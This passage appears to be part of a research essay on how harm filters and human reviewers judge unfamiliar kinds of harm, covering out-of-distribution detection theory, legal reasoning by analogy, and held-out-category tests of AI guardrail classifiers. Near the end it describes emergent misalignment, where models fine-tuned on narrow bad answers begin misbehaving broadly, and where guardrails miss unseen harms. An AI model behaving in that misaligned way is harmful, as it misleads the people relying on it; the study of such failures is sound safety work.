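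Even the 0.3% holds only if the future resembles the past, because the calculation uses the same p for past and future cases. A toy inspector with 1,000 clean files from the years before strong magnets became cheap has learned nothing about how many magnet sets will arrive next year. The rule also assumes that the event would have been recorded if it had happened. If the files have no field for magnetism, they will show zero magnet hazards whether or not there were any, so a count of zero for a new factor may not reflect any observation.

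### Detecting unfamiliar cases

An evaluator that can't be sure of judging a new kind of case correctly might still be able to abstain. Theorists study this as out-of-distribution detection. The learner trains only on familiar cases, then must sort familiar cases into their classes and flag everything else.

Fang, Li and colleagues examined when this is possible in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They count detection as learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can get arbitrarily close to the best available rule for any familiar and unfamiliar populations within a permitted range.

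If the range includes every possible pair of populations, detection isn't learnable, because some pairs overlap and a detector can't reliably classify an input that could have come from either population. Ruling out overlap isn't enough to make detection learnable. The theorem for that case assumes that the class of rules has limited flexibility (technically, a finite VC dimension), that for any input some rule would flag it, and that the rules can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. Ordinary neural networks generally meet the first condition, and Fang and colleagues consider the second mild.

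They also found that when only finitely many familiar populations are possible and the inputs lie in a bounded region, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar population, a single rule can do nearly as well as possible both on the familiar cases and on every permitted unfamiliar population. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) removed the limit on flexibility and let the learner collect as many examples as it needed. A lack of overlap between in-distribution and OOD cases still wasn't enough to guarantee that the learner could tell them apart, but several stronger assumptions were.

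| What one assumes about the two populations | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| They don't overlap | No |
| They are separated by a gap of at least a known size | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and one of them has a smooth density | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a region without holes or dents | Not with two or more features |
| The same, and the familiar inputs are spread continuously | Yes, but no sample size is enough for all cases |

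When there is a gap, every unfamiliar input lies more than a certain distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. With enough examples, it will rarely flag a familiar case by mistake.

A new category may well satisfy this assumption, because a request about baccarat can be far from anything in a collection of fraud and hate speech. New factors, like those in the magnet set and the DNA study, are much less likely to satisfy it. On the ethics board's list, a harmful study can have the same description as a harmless one, so the two populations overlap and no detector that works from the list can separate them.

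Detectors built on an ordinary classifier's confidence or internal features have a further problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs has no reason to learn what distinguishes either from an airplane. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used its features to detect dogs. The detector scored 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5, because the network's features for dogs were similar to those for cats.

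Adding an "anything else" class helped only when its examples resembled the new cases that came later. When the examples were cups and skyscrapers, a network also trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines could flag bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters. Deployed detectors have the same problem.

### Does broad pretraining change the picture?

One reply is that developers now rarely train a classifier from scratch. They start with a model that has already learned from an enormous collection of text or images, which probably included baccarat, swallowed magnets and genetic privacy. Few cases would then fall outside its training population. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) made an early version of this argument, reporting that broad pretraining improves accuracy under many kinds of distribution shift, though not all.

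There is good evidence for the reply, but some of it shows that a model has seen many kinds of cases, not that it can handle unfamiliar ones. CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images on the web, does well on sketches and paintings, where older models trained on photographs did poorly. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found at least 16 million such pictures in a web collection of the kind used to train CLIP. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images, leaving such pictures out, it did noticeably worse on sketches and paintings.

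A filter whose model handles gambling because its training data covered gambling protects customers just as well as one whose model generalizes from other harms. But the difference matters a great deal for predicting how a model will handle a harm that nobody has written about. Outsiders often can't tell whether the training data covered a kind of harm because, as *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) observes, they can't measure how far a new case lies outside the pretraining data without having that data.

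Exposure is only part of the explanation, however. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six kinds of image distortion to be new even to models trained on the web. The best models matched or beat the best human observers. That is impressive, but the objects were familiar and only their appearance was new. The result doesn't settle what happens when the reason for calling something harmful is new.

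Pretraining also solves only part of the problem. It can bring old and new inputs closer together, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the task rule or the safety policy can still change. A model's training text may explain what baccarat is without indicating that this particular bank objects to it. But that text also contains many opinions about what is harmful and why, which the theorems above don't count as labels. Experiments are needed to find out how much those opinions help.

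The impossibility theorems concern worst cases. Each proof constructs a world in which the learner fails, but nobody has shown that real harms are scattered among harmless things the way even numbers are scattered among odd ones. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data are more regular than the worst cases in the theory. That seems plausible for new forms of harm and for many new categories.

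Still, any guarantee needs an assumption that connects the old cases with the new ones, and the theorems don't provide it. For fraud and gambling, the assumption might be that luring people into losing money is bad in both. Someone could defend it by explaining why the loss matters, but the label "harmful" doesn't include that explanation.

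## The dispute over analogy and principle in law and ethics

To extend past verdicts to a new case, an evaluator needs an explanation of the harm. Some lawyers and moral philosophers look for it in the past cases themselves, and others in the principles behind them. Skeptics hold that people who seem to reason from past cases are doing something else.

### Which likenesses count

The advice to treat like cases alike is useless until someone decides which similarities matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on precedent notes that a knife is like a gun if the question is about weapons and like a teaspoon if it is about cutlery. Caputo recalls an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a father takes off his hat before entering a church and expects his son to learn from this. The boy can't tell from the act alone which parts of it to copy, including whether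 he must use the same hand as his father.

Counting shared properties can't show which past case a new one most resembles, as the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s. Suppose the items are a fraudulent email, a request for help with baccarat, and a bread recipe. If a property is any way of picking out some, all or none of the three, there are 2^3 = 8 properties. The baccarat request shares two of them with the fraudulent email, one that only those two have and one that all three have. It also shares two with the recipe. Among n items, any two share 2^(n−2) properties. So the baccarat request is no more like the fraud than like the recipe unless some properties count for more than others.

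The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that a perfectly consistent record doesn't solve the problem either. Something is "grue" if it is examined before 2031 and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both the generalization that all emeralds are green and the generalization that all emeralds are grue. But an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green if the first generalization is true and blue if the second is.

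Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Suppose "grue" means green if examined before 2031 and otherwise blue, and "bleen" means blue if examined before 2031 and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with these words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2031, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a date. Goodman concluded that "green" is the better word for predictions only because it is "entrenched", meaning that people have a long history of using it to make them.

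Judgments of harm have the same problem, with less contrived rules. A filter trained on fraud, hate speech and violence might have learned that luring people into losing money is harmful, or that it is harmful except in games of chance. None of its examples involves a game of chance, so they fit both rules. Entrenchment doesn't settle which rule to use, since many countries have long treated gambling as an exception.

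### A companion chatbot

The rival positions are easier to compare on a single invented case. Suppose an app store's reviewer has to decide whether to reject a companion chatbot, an AI program that people talk to as a friend. Its users are adults who agreed to its terms, and many have come to depend on it. The reviewer has three past decisions to draw on:

- She rejected a dating app that used fake profiles to get money from lonely people.
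- She rejected a slot-machine game that paid out at unpredictable intervals, because people who had freely signed up found they couldn't stop.
- She accepted a map app, although many of its users can no longer find their way without it.

The chatbot could be any of three products. A swindling chatbot claims to be a human admirer and asks for money, which is the dating fraud in a new form. A teasing chatbot is openly a machine, but it is affectionate at unpredictable moments so that people keep checking it. Companionship products are new to the reviewer, but she has dealt with unpredictable rewards and compulsive use before.

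An undemanding chatbot uses no tricks and never needs anything from its users. After a year, many users have lost patience with friends who do need things, a change they never wanted. If this is a real harm, it is a new factor, because the reviewer's files contain nothing about how an app affects people's other relationships.

### Analogy without a full theory

In *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), the law professor Edward Levi described legal reasoning as reasoning by example and rejected the "pretense" that law is a system of known rules that a judge applies. He wrote that "the classification changes as the classification is made". If the reviewer rejects the teasing chatbot because it resembles the slot-machine game, the category "games people can't stop playing" widens to "apps people can't stop using", and the next reviewer starts from the wider category.

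The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning*, breaks reasoning by analogy into five steps. A past case has certain features. The new case shares some of them and has at least one that the past case lacks. The law treated the past case in a certain way. Some principle explains that treatment. Because the principle also covers the new case, the new case should be treated the same way. Sunstein calls finding the principle the crucial step and the most difficult.

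Sunstein thinks this principle can be quite shallow. Three reviewers might object to the slot-machine game because it made people unhappy, because it took away their freedom, or because it encouraged greed. They can still agree that an app shouldn't exploit people who can't stop, without settling which objection is right. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. Alexander criticizes the whole approach in *Bad Beginnings* (1996), where he illustrates the idea with lost property. People with quite different political philosophies can agree that a brooch found in a window frame is more like banknotes found on a shop floor than like gold rings found at the bottom of a pool.

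Sunstein also considers grand principles dangerous. Caputo reports his example of *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld forced sterilization. Holmes did use an analogy, but Sunstein argues that Holmes was really reasoning from a very general principle of public welfare, without testing it against more modest principles that could explain the same precedents.

This approach handles the swindling chatbot easily, and it can handle the teasing one because the reviewers' shared explanation covers it. Their agreement ends with the undemanding chatbot. The reviewer who cares about happiness may object to the lost friendships, while the one who cares about freedom may see only adults doing as they like. They agreed about the slot-machine game without settling their deeper reasons, but they need those reasons to judge this chatbot.

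Critics argue that analogy needs a principle from the start. Harvard's *Legal Reasoning* asks how a judge should treat a car, given a ruling that trains are inherently dangerous and wagons are not. A car is made of metal, like a train, but it has four wheels, like a wagon. To decide which similarity matters, the judge needs some idea of what makes a vehicle dangerous, such as being hard to control. Sunstein accepts much of this argument. According to Caputo, he admitted early on that analogy depends on criteria it can't produce, and in 2001 he agreed with Dworkin that choosing among analogies requires principles.

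Others defend analogy as it stands. *Legal Reason* (2005) argues that it is a valid form of reasoning, based on an innate ability to recognize the general in the particular that lawyers share with everyone else. Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, argue that people begin by perceiving a similarity, but that their knowledge and training shape what they perceive. If so, an experienced reviewer might well see what is wrong with the undemanding chatbot, but she would be drawing on knowledge of friendship that is not in her files.

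### Principles that justify the record

Ronald Dworkin, the best-known opponent of this modesty about principles, thought that a good legal decision must, in Caputo's summary, fit the existing law and justify it by showing it in its best moral light. The judge thinks of principles that could settle the case, discards any that conflict with most of the important precedents or express no idea of justice, and chooses the morally best of those that remain.

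The app reviewer might start with four candidates:

- Anything an adult agrees to is acceptable.
- Apps may not make people dependent on them.
- Apps may not trick or hook people for profit.
- Apps may not leave people less able to live as they would choose.

Her slot-machine decision rules out the principle about agreement, because the players had agreed. Her map decision rules out the principle about dependence. The other two principles fit all three decisions, and the teasing chatbot is harmful under both. They give different results for the undemanding chatbot, which tricks nobody but leaves people with fewer friends than they want. If the reviewer thinks the principle about living as one chooses is morally better, she can reject the undemanding chatbot for a harm not found in any of her past decisions.

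This goes further than the formal models of precedent, in which adding a new factor only leaves the case open. Unlike a checklist of deception and compulsion, the principle also gives the reviewer a reason to find out how users' lives have changed. But the precedents only narrowed her options. She used her moral judgment to choose among them, and a colleague with the same files could prefer the principle about tricks and hooks. Dworkin conceded that each judge comes to rely on a fairly individual conception of law, which makes judgments "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis".

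The requirement of fit can also preserve old mistakes. If the reviewer's office had wrongly accepted a dozen apps that isolated their users, any principle that fit those decisions would have to tolerate isolation. The usual reply, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a principle drawn from an imperfect record may still be close enough to the correct one to deserve some weight. A judge can also discount the worst precedents. Lamond (2006) explains in *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* that, in Dworkin's terms, a case without a convincing rationale has no "gravitational force". That helps with a few bad decisions, but much less when everyone in the office has overlooked the same harm.

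### Rules or plain moral reasoning

Larry Alexander, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks analogy cannot by itself justify a legal decision. He argues that a judge can justify a decision only by deducing it from an authoritative rule or by showing that it is morally right. In his view, past cases can bind later judges by laying down rules, and where no rule applies, the judge should work out what is morally right.

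Besides Sunstein, Alexander mainly criticizes the legal theorist Scott Brewer, who describes analogy as a cycle. A judge who is unsure which past cases resemble the new one guesses a rule that would sort them. She tests the rule against the reasons that might explain it, adjusts one or the other, and then applies the resulting rule. Brewer compares this to reflective equilibrium, a method in moral philosophy in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree.

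Alexander accepts that reflective equilibrium may be the best way to reason about morality, but he says it differs from legal analogy in three ways. Moral reasoners test principles against their own judgments and treat other people's as evidence, while a judge has to accept the verdicts of earlier courts. Moral reasoners can also change their minds about a case, but a judge can't revise a precedent to suit her principles. And the judge knows a precedent only through the written opinion, whose author chose the facts that seemed to matter at the time.

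Case files include only the facts someone thought relevant, which is a serious problem when a new factor emerges. Suppose the map app had also damaged people's friendships, perhaps because they stopped asking one another for directions and lifts. The reviewer's file wouldn't include this, since nobody thought it relevant to a map. So even after learning about this kind of harm from the chatbot, she couldn't check her old cases for it without investigating the apps again.

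Emily Sherwin, who has often written with Alexander, shares his doubts but finds some use in reasoning by analogy. Citing her, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several indirect benefits. Analogy exposes judges to a wider variety of facts than one dispute can, makes them consider what other judges thought, and restrains their individual enthusiasms. Sherwin also notes that modern judges openly make law for future cases, sometimes by announcing rules and sometimes by stating principles or reasons.

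For Alexander and Sherwin, the reviewer's past decisions would help most if she had also written rules at the time. A rule against impersonating people to get money would cover the swindling chatbot. A rule about games wouldn't cover the teasing chatbot, and no rule would cover the undemanding one, so she would have to judge both on their merits. On this view, a new category can depart from past cases as much as a new factor does, depending on how broadly she worded the rule.

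The view that precedents are rules fits awkwardly with what courts do. A later court can decline to follow a ruling that seems to cover its case by pointing to a difference the earlier court never mentioned. Even a lower court can do this with a higher court's ruling, although it cannot overrule it. The encyclopedia therefore describes another view, in which a precedent records how the reasons balanced on one set of facts. Later courts must accept that result, but different facts in a new case can change the balance.

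That is a good objection to Alexander's account of law, but it matters less for an app store, because its reviewer can treat old verdicts as just evidence.

### Working outward from clear cases

Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin trusted cases far more than Alexander does, partly because of their work in the 1970s with a US national commission on the ethics of research with human subjects. Its members largely agreed about which experiments were acceptable but gave conflicting reasons. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Jonsen and Toulmin argue that people are often surer of a verdict on a particular case than of any principle that might support it, so an ethicist should start from a paradigm case and work outward, becoming less confident as the cases become less like it.

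One of their historical examples is lending at interest. Medieval theologians condemned anyone who profited from lending to a neighbor in need. As trade grew, casuists asked whether it was also wrong for a merchant to profit from a loan if he gave up other profits to make it, or if he shared the risk of a voyage. They came to accept several kinds of payment by noticing how these loans differed from the paradigm case.

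The reviewer could handle the swindling chatbot this way with confidence, and the teasing one with a little less. The undemanding chatbot ought to make her unsure, which would be better than being confidently wrong. But she will be unsure only if she notices how much it differs from her clear cases, and it closely resembles the map app on the facts in her files. Adults signed up for each product, nobody lied to them, and they now depend on it.

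The bioethicist John Arras raised a similar difficulty in 1991. He argued that casuists need some view of what matters before they can describe a case, and that a method built on a community's settled judgments may overlook problems the community hasn't recognized. For the same reason, the commission's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Its members may have agreed because they shared a background, and people with a shared background can overlook the same things.

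### When a factor changes sides

The formal models of precedent assume that a factor always favors the same side. Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher, thinks moral reasons don't work like that. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but Dancy says it stops being a reason if you learn that they stole the book from a library. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he concludes that moral judgment doesn't depend on principles, a view known as particularism.

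Dependence seems to behave as Dancy describes. It counted heavily against the slot-machine game but hardly against the map app, and a patient's dependence on a pacemaker is evidence that the pacemaker works. Consent can also count in favor of a product in one case and against it in another. People's wish to keep their map app is a reason to leave them alone, but a man's plea to keep the teasing chatbot may show how dependent it has made him.

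A particularist would therefore expect even a new category to be difficult, because familiar factors may count differently in new combinations. A new factor is no harder in principle, since a perceptive person doesn't rely on a list of factors that would need updating. The position's weakness is that it gives little guidance to people who aren't perceptive or to anyone designing a machine. The philosopher Brad Hooker has also objected that committed particularists would be hard to trust, because others couldn't predict what they would do.

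Generalists, who think morality follows principles, reply that a fuller description removes the exception. Perhaps consent from someone who is able to stop always counts against harm, even though consent as such does not. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that reasons can depend on context and still follow principles, because a principle can state the conditions under which a fact counts.

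They seem right, but as with the two blood-clot drugs, somebody has to notice the exception before anyone can write it in. This makes particularism a bigger problem for an automatic filter than for a philosopher, who can stop and think about the pacemaker.

### The dispute in AI alignment

In a 2025 article first drafted in spring 2024, Caputo argues that AI alignment repeats the dispute between Dworkin and Sunstein. He pairs Dworkin with Constitutional AI, a method of training a model with feedback from an AI model that judges answers against a written list of principles. He pairs Sunstein with case repositories, collections of judged cases that some researchers want AI systems to consult. Those researchers cite Sunstein themselves.

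The match with Dworkin is loose, as Caputo partly acknowledges. He compares Dworkin's test of fit to pretraining, in which a model learns patterns from an enormous amount of text. But Dworkin's judge rejects any reading of the record that expresses no idea of justice, and pretraining has no such step. Dworkin's judge also finds principles by interpreting past decisions, whereas a company can write a constitution without consulting any. A specific principle in such a document is more like one of Alexander's authoritative rules.

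A verdict that seems to come from a very general principle may depend on countless examples of how people have used the principle's words. Caputo describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models little more than an instruction to do what is good for humanity. This worked fairly well, but the researchers warned that the models had to interpret the phrase themselves, presumably from patterns in their training text, and that the interpretation would depend on culture and probably vary by language and era.

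Case repositories have the opposite difficulty, because someone has to choose which differences between cases to include. The researchers began with existing case studies and questions from an online legal-advice forum, and asked legal experts which facts would change their view of a good answer. The experts named facts such as the user's location and whether vulnerable people were involved. A language model then wrote new versions of the cases with these facts changed, and members of the public judged the results.

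Caputo objects that the experts decide at the outset which differences can matter. A repository about companion chatbots could vary the users' age, spending and hours of use in thousands of combinations without ever mentioning their friends. He suggests letting a model vary the cases more freely while the public discusses them. He would also combine the two methods, so that people choose principles and then clarify them by judging sample cases. That would make a new factor more likely to come up, since a participant could object to something no expert had listed, though it wouldn't guarantee that anyone did.

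Sunstein's reason for avoiding deep theory applies well to AI, because a single model may serve millions of people who disagree about morality. Dworkin's reason for respecting past decisions applies less well. He believed that a political community should treat its members according to one coherent set of principles, and that judges therefore owe past decisions some weight even when those decisions are a poor guide to what is best. There is no comparable obligation to keep a harm filter consistent with its old training labels.

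Courts also publish reasons, which lawyers can attack and higher courts can reject. A language model can write out its reasons too, but they may not be what produced the verdict. Caputo notes that judges, too, can reach a result first and find the argument afterwards. Unlike a judge, however, a model can be retrained with a whole category of harm removed from its training examples, so researchers can see which verdicts change.

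## Tests of harm classifiers on categories left out of training

Researchers can simulate a new category of harm by leaving an existing one out of a classifier's training data. They start with messages labeled for harm and sorted by topic, such as fraud, violence and privacy. They train one classifier on all the messages and another on those left after they delete every example of one topic. Then they test both classifiers on new messages about the deleted topic, called the held-out category.

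Some topics are hard even with training, so researchers need to compare the score on a held-out topic with the fully trained classifier's score. A score of 77 on a held-out topic is bad if the fully trained classifier scores 95, but good if it also scores 77.

### One guardrail and four missing topics

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, ran this test on LEG, a small guardrail model that labels a prompt safe or unsafe and highlights the words that support its verdict. They built LEG on an 86-million-parameter version of the language model DeBERTa and trained it on WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts in which every prompt has a label and the unsafe ones also have a topic. They then picked four topics at random, deleted all the training examples on those topics, and trained LEG again.

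| Topic | F1 with full training | F1 with the four topics removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| False information and disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

For three of the four topics, deleting the examples made almost no difference. The rise on violence is too small to mean anything, since a single miss among 39 harmful prompts would give a score of 98.7.

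These scores seem to measure only misses. If only the unsafe prompts are assigned topics, each topic's test contains no harmless prompts, so the classifier can't raise a false alarm. Precision is then 100%, and the share of harmful prompts caught is F1/(2 − F1), with F1 written as a fraction. On copyright, LEG would have caught about 77% of harmful prompts with full training and 45% without the copyright examples. On fraud, the share would have dropped from 82% to 80%.

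A classifier that flagged every message about violence would also get a perfect score on such a test. Islam and Surdeanu tested the fully trained LEG on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. LEG wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless prompts. They report no such test for the version trained without the four topics, so its false-alarm rate on those topics is unknown.

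### Why copyright was different

Copyright wasn't simply the hardest topic. With full training, LEG did worse on stereotypes and discrimination (77.4) than on copyright (87.3).

A more likely explanation is that the remaining data covered topics similar to the other three. WildGuardMix has two topics about false information, and Islam and Surdeanu deleted only one of them. Prompts about cyberattacks and private data probably helped with fraud, and hateful prompts may have helped with violence. No other topic on the list is obviously similar to copyright. Asking a chatbot for the full text of a novel is harmless if the novel is two hundred years old, but not if it came out last year, because someone still owns the rights. Ownership hardly matters for the other topics.

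The words that LEG highlights fit this explanation. When Islam and Surdeanu hid the three words LEG had marked most confidently in each prompt, its overall score on WildGuardMix fell from 87.1 to 77.0, so its verdicts depend partly on particular words. Requests for help with violence usually contain such words, but a request that violates copyright may not contain any. Even with full training, LEG's highlighting was least accurate on copyright, where it scored 47.7, compared with 67.6 for the next lowest category.

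Four topics are too few to confirm this. Islam and Surdeanu call the copyright result "still reasonable" for an unseen topic, which seems generous if the classifier missed more than half of the harmful prompts.

Fraud, disinformation and violence were therefore new categories for the retrained classifier. Copyright is closer to a new factor, at least if we count only the labeled examples.

### Removing a whole list of policies

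Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, held out much more at once. Their system, also called PolicyMem, judges a chatbot's response by comparing it with written policies. It turns the response, together with the user's question, into an arrow of length one in a space with 256 dimensions. It turns each policy into a flat region of that space with eight dimensions. The response's score for a policy is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto the region:

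e = ‖Uᵀz‖²

Here z is the arrow, and the columns of U are directions that are perpendicular to each other and span the region. The score is 1 if the arrow lies within the region and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. A response's coverage score is its highest score across all policies.

Bei and colleagues used five public benchmarks, each with its own taxonomy, or organized list of harms, containing 77 policies in total. For each benchmark, they trained a system on the other four, removed the omitted benchmark's policies, and computed coverage scores for that benchmark's test responses. A harmful response could then get a high score only by resembling something the remaining policies prohibit.

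The results are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.6 and 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

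The average AUROC was 0.958 with all the policies in place and 0.930 when the test benchmark's policies and examples were missing. Out of 1,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless item, the number ranked in the wrong order would rise from 42 to 70. That is an increase of two-thirds, but the ranking is still very good.

This result is weaker evidence about new categories than it appears, because safety benchmarks tend to list the same familiar harms. Removing one benchmark's policy on violence still leaves similar policies from the others. Bei and colleagues' theorem guarantees a high coverage score only when the missing policy is close to one the system already has.

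AUROC also leaves out the choice of cutoff, the score at which a filter starts blocking, which every working filter needs. Bei and colleagues warn that their results don't show that one cutoff would suit every taxonomy. Islam and Surdeanu raised LEG's F1 score from 67 to 75 on ToxicChat, a collection of messages that users sent to a chatbot, just by changing the cutoff.

In another experiment, Bei and colleagues added the written policies from one benchmark without any labeled examples from it. PolicyMem's detection score reached 92% of its score when also trained on the examples. But it was poor at identifying which policy a response violated until it had about 50 examples per policy. A classifier may therefore flag a new kind of harm without giving its operators much idea of what is wrong.

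### Changing the whole dataset

Classifiers often do much worse on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Islam and Surdeanu trained LEG separately on three collections and tested each version on all three. Each column below uses a single set of test messages, so differences within a column can't come from a different mix of harmful and harmless messages.

| LEG trained on | F1 on Aegis 2.0 | F1 on WildGuardMix | F1 on ToxicChat |
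|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 75.6 | 67.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.1 | 86.9 | 55.3 |
| ToxicChat | 78.6 | 66.7 | 68.7 |

Classifiers trained on another collection scored 11 to 20 points lower on WildGuardMix than those trained on WildGuardMix itself, although removing three of WildGuardMix's four topics from training had lowered scores by at most one point. But the losses vary, and training on Aegis 2.0 worked almost as well for ToxicChat as training on ToxicChat did.

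A detector of harmful memes can do no better than guessing on kinds of memes it wasn't trained on. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) trained a detector called ProCap on memes about COVID-19. Its macro-F1 score, the average of its F1 scores for harmful and harmless memes, was 80.8 on other memes from the same collection. It scored 47.3 on a collection of hateful memes from Facebook and 49.8 on political memes, and guessing would give about 50.

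Saha and colleagues suspect that detectors learn to recognize the people and events that recur in a collection of memes, without learning what makes a meme harmful. To test this, they built a set of memes in which the picture and caption are harmless separately but harmful together. In one, banknotes emerge from a machine above the words "look like a million bucks", which suggests counterfeiting. One model described the picture and caption correctly but called the meme benign.

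Six open models usually described the pictures and captions well, but only 52% to 76% of their explanations identified why the combination was harmful, depending on the model and the instructions. The two blood-clot drugs pose the same difficulty.

### Why changing the dataset does so much damage

A new dataset can differ from the training data in many ways besides its subjects. In a 2026 contest organized by PAN, a series of shared tasks in text analysis, entrants had to judge whether an AI system's written reasoning was unsafe. Condrey (2026) reports in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* that one classifier's macro-F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.834 on validation data, which resembled the training data, and 0.448 on the contest's test.

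The training reasoning texts were each in a single language and were 8,000 to 12,000 characters long. The test texts averaged 424 characters and came in more than fifteen languages. The two sets differ mostly in form, so the drop in performance is weak evidence of how well classifiers handle new categories.

Scores on familiar data can be misleading. The classifier with the best validation score did worse on the contest's test than a simple method based on word frequencies, whose own score fell from 0.793 in validation to 0.500 on the test. Condrey got better results by splitting the task. A large language model judged whether the user's request was harmful, and a program searched the reasoning for refusals in 22 languages. This approach scored 0.640, or 0.660 with further signals added. The best entry in the contest scored 0.75.

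Labels can also mean different things in different datasets. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, examined two popular datasets in which annotators had compared pairs of chatbot responses. In one, the preferred response was only the safer of the two, and an AI judge rated 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe. In the other, annotators had often rejected a response because it was unhelpful, and the judge rated 87.2% of the rejected responses safe. A classifier that took "preferred" to mean "safe" would learn conflicting standards of safety from the two datasets, so if it were trained on one and failed on the other, that wouldn't show that it had trouble with new harms.

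Tests that change the whole dataset therefore exaggerate how hard a new subject is. Tests that delete a topic understate the difficulty, because the held-out messages share the style and labeling rules of the training messages. A new kind of harm often comes with new vocabulary and new users, so a filter's performance on it may well fall between the two sets of results.

### Categories with few examples

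Kumar and colleagues also compared common and rare categories in safety training, which teaches a language model to avoid harmful responses. They used pairs of safe and harmful responses to train three models that had no previous safety training. They then sorted the prompts by kind of harm and counted a category as rare if it made up less than 5% of the training prompts. The rare categories together made up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts.

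With ordinary training, the models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test prompts in the rare categories and 16.5% of those in the common ones. When Kumar and colleagues used the same training data in stages, from easy examples to harder ones, the rates fell to 7.5% and 4.4%. For malware and cyberattacks, which made up only 2.1% of the training prompts, the rate fell from 24.2% to 3.8%.

The number of examples on a topic doesn't by itself determine how well a model handles it. The new training method cut the gap between rare and common categories from 13 percentage points to 3, although harmful responses were still about 1.7 times as frequent in the rare categories.

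This is only indirect evidence about harm classifiers. The rare categories that appeared in training were not entirely new to the models, and the prompts in those categories may have been harder for other reasons. The experiment also measured what the models wrote, and a model can comply with a request that it would classify as harmful.

### Do different harms share machinery?

Good results on held-out topics would be less surprising if models used the same mechanism for different kinds of harm. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such a mechanism in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They removed at most about one parameter in 100,000, choosing those that contributed to harmful responses but were less important for ordinary tasks.

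Removing parameters identified using examples of one kind of harm also reduced harmful output of other kinds. Removing the set identified from malware, for example, reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The researchers excluded prompts that belonged to both categories, so the privacy tests left out requests for malware that steals personal data. The sets identified from different harms overlapped considerably, but they shared almost no parameters with the set that mattered for answering trivia questions. The models kept most of their ordinary abilities after the removal, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests.

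Orgad and colleagues found that recognizing harm was largely separate from producing it. After the removal, the models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. The parameters that different harms share are therefore needed for writing harmful responses, not for recognizing harm, which is what a classifier does. Their existence doesn't show that the models have a general concept of harm that a classifier could apply to anything new.

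Orgad and colleagues found that the parameters behind harmful output were separate from those behind ordinary abilities mainly in models that had been through safety training. In one family of models, they watched this separation develop from one stage of training to the next. Different harms may share parameters partly because developers trained the models to refuse all of them. If so, a harm that no developer had thought of might not share those parameters.

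Related evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. When developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on bad answers about one narrow subject, it can start behaving badly on unrelated subjects. Orgad and colleagues studied this with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Removing a small set of parameters before the fine-tuning reduced the spread to other subjects, and a set found from one subject often worked for another. Removing the parameters behind harmful responses didn't stop the spread, so the two sets were different.

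In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad behavior, such as giving bad medical advice, can start behaving badly in other ways without fine-tuning examples of them. A harm classifier needs to generalize similarly in its judgments. But the model's other bad behavior isn't necessarily new to it, because its pretraining text describes plenty of bad behavior.

### What pretraining had already supplied

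The held-out tests have the same problem, because the held-out categories were missing only from the last stage of training. Islam and Surdeanu deleted four topics from LEG's labeled examples, but not from the text DeBERTa had already learned from. That text almost certainly included discussions of fraud and violence, often in disapproving terms. PolicyMem also started from a pretrained language model.

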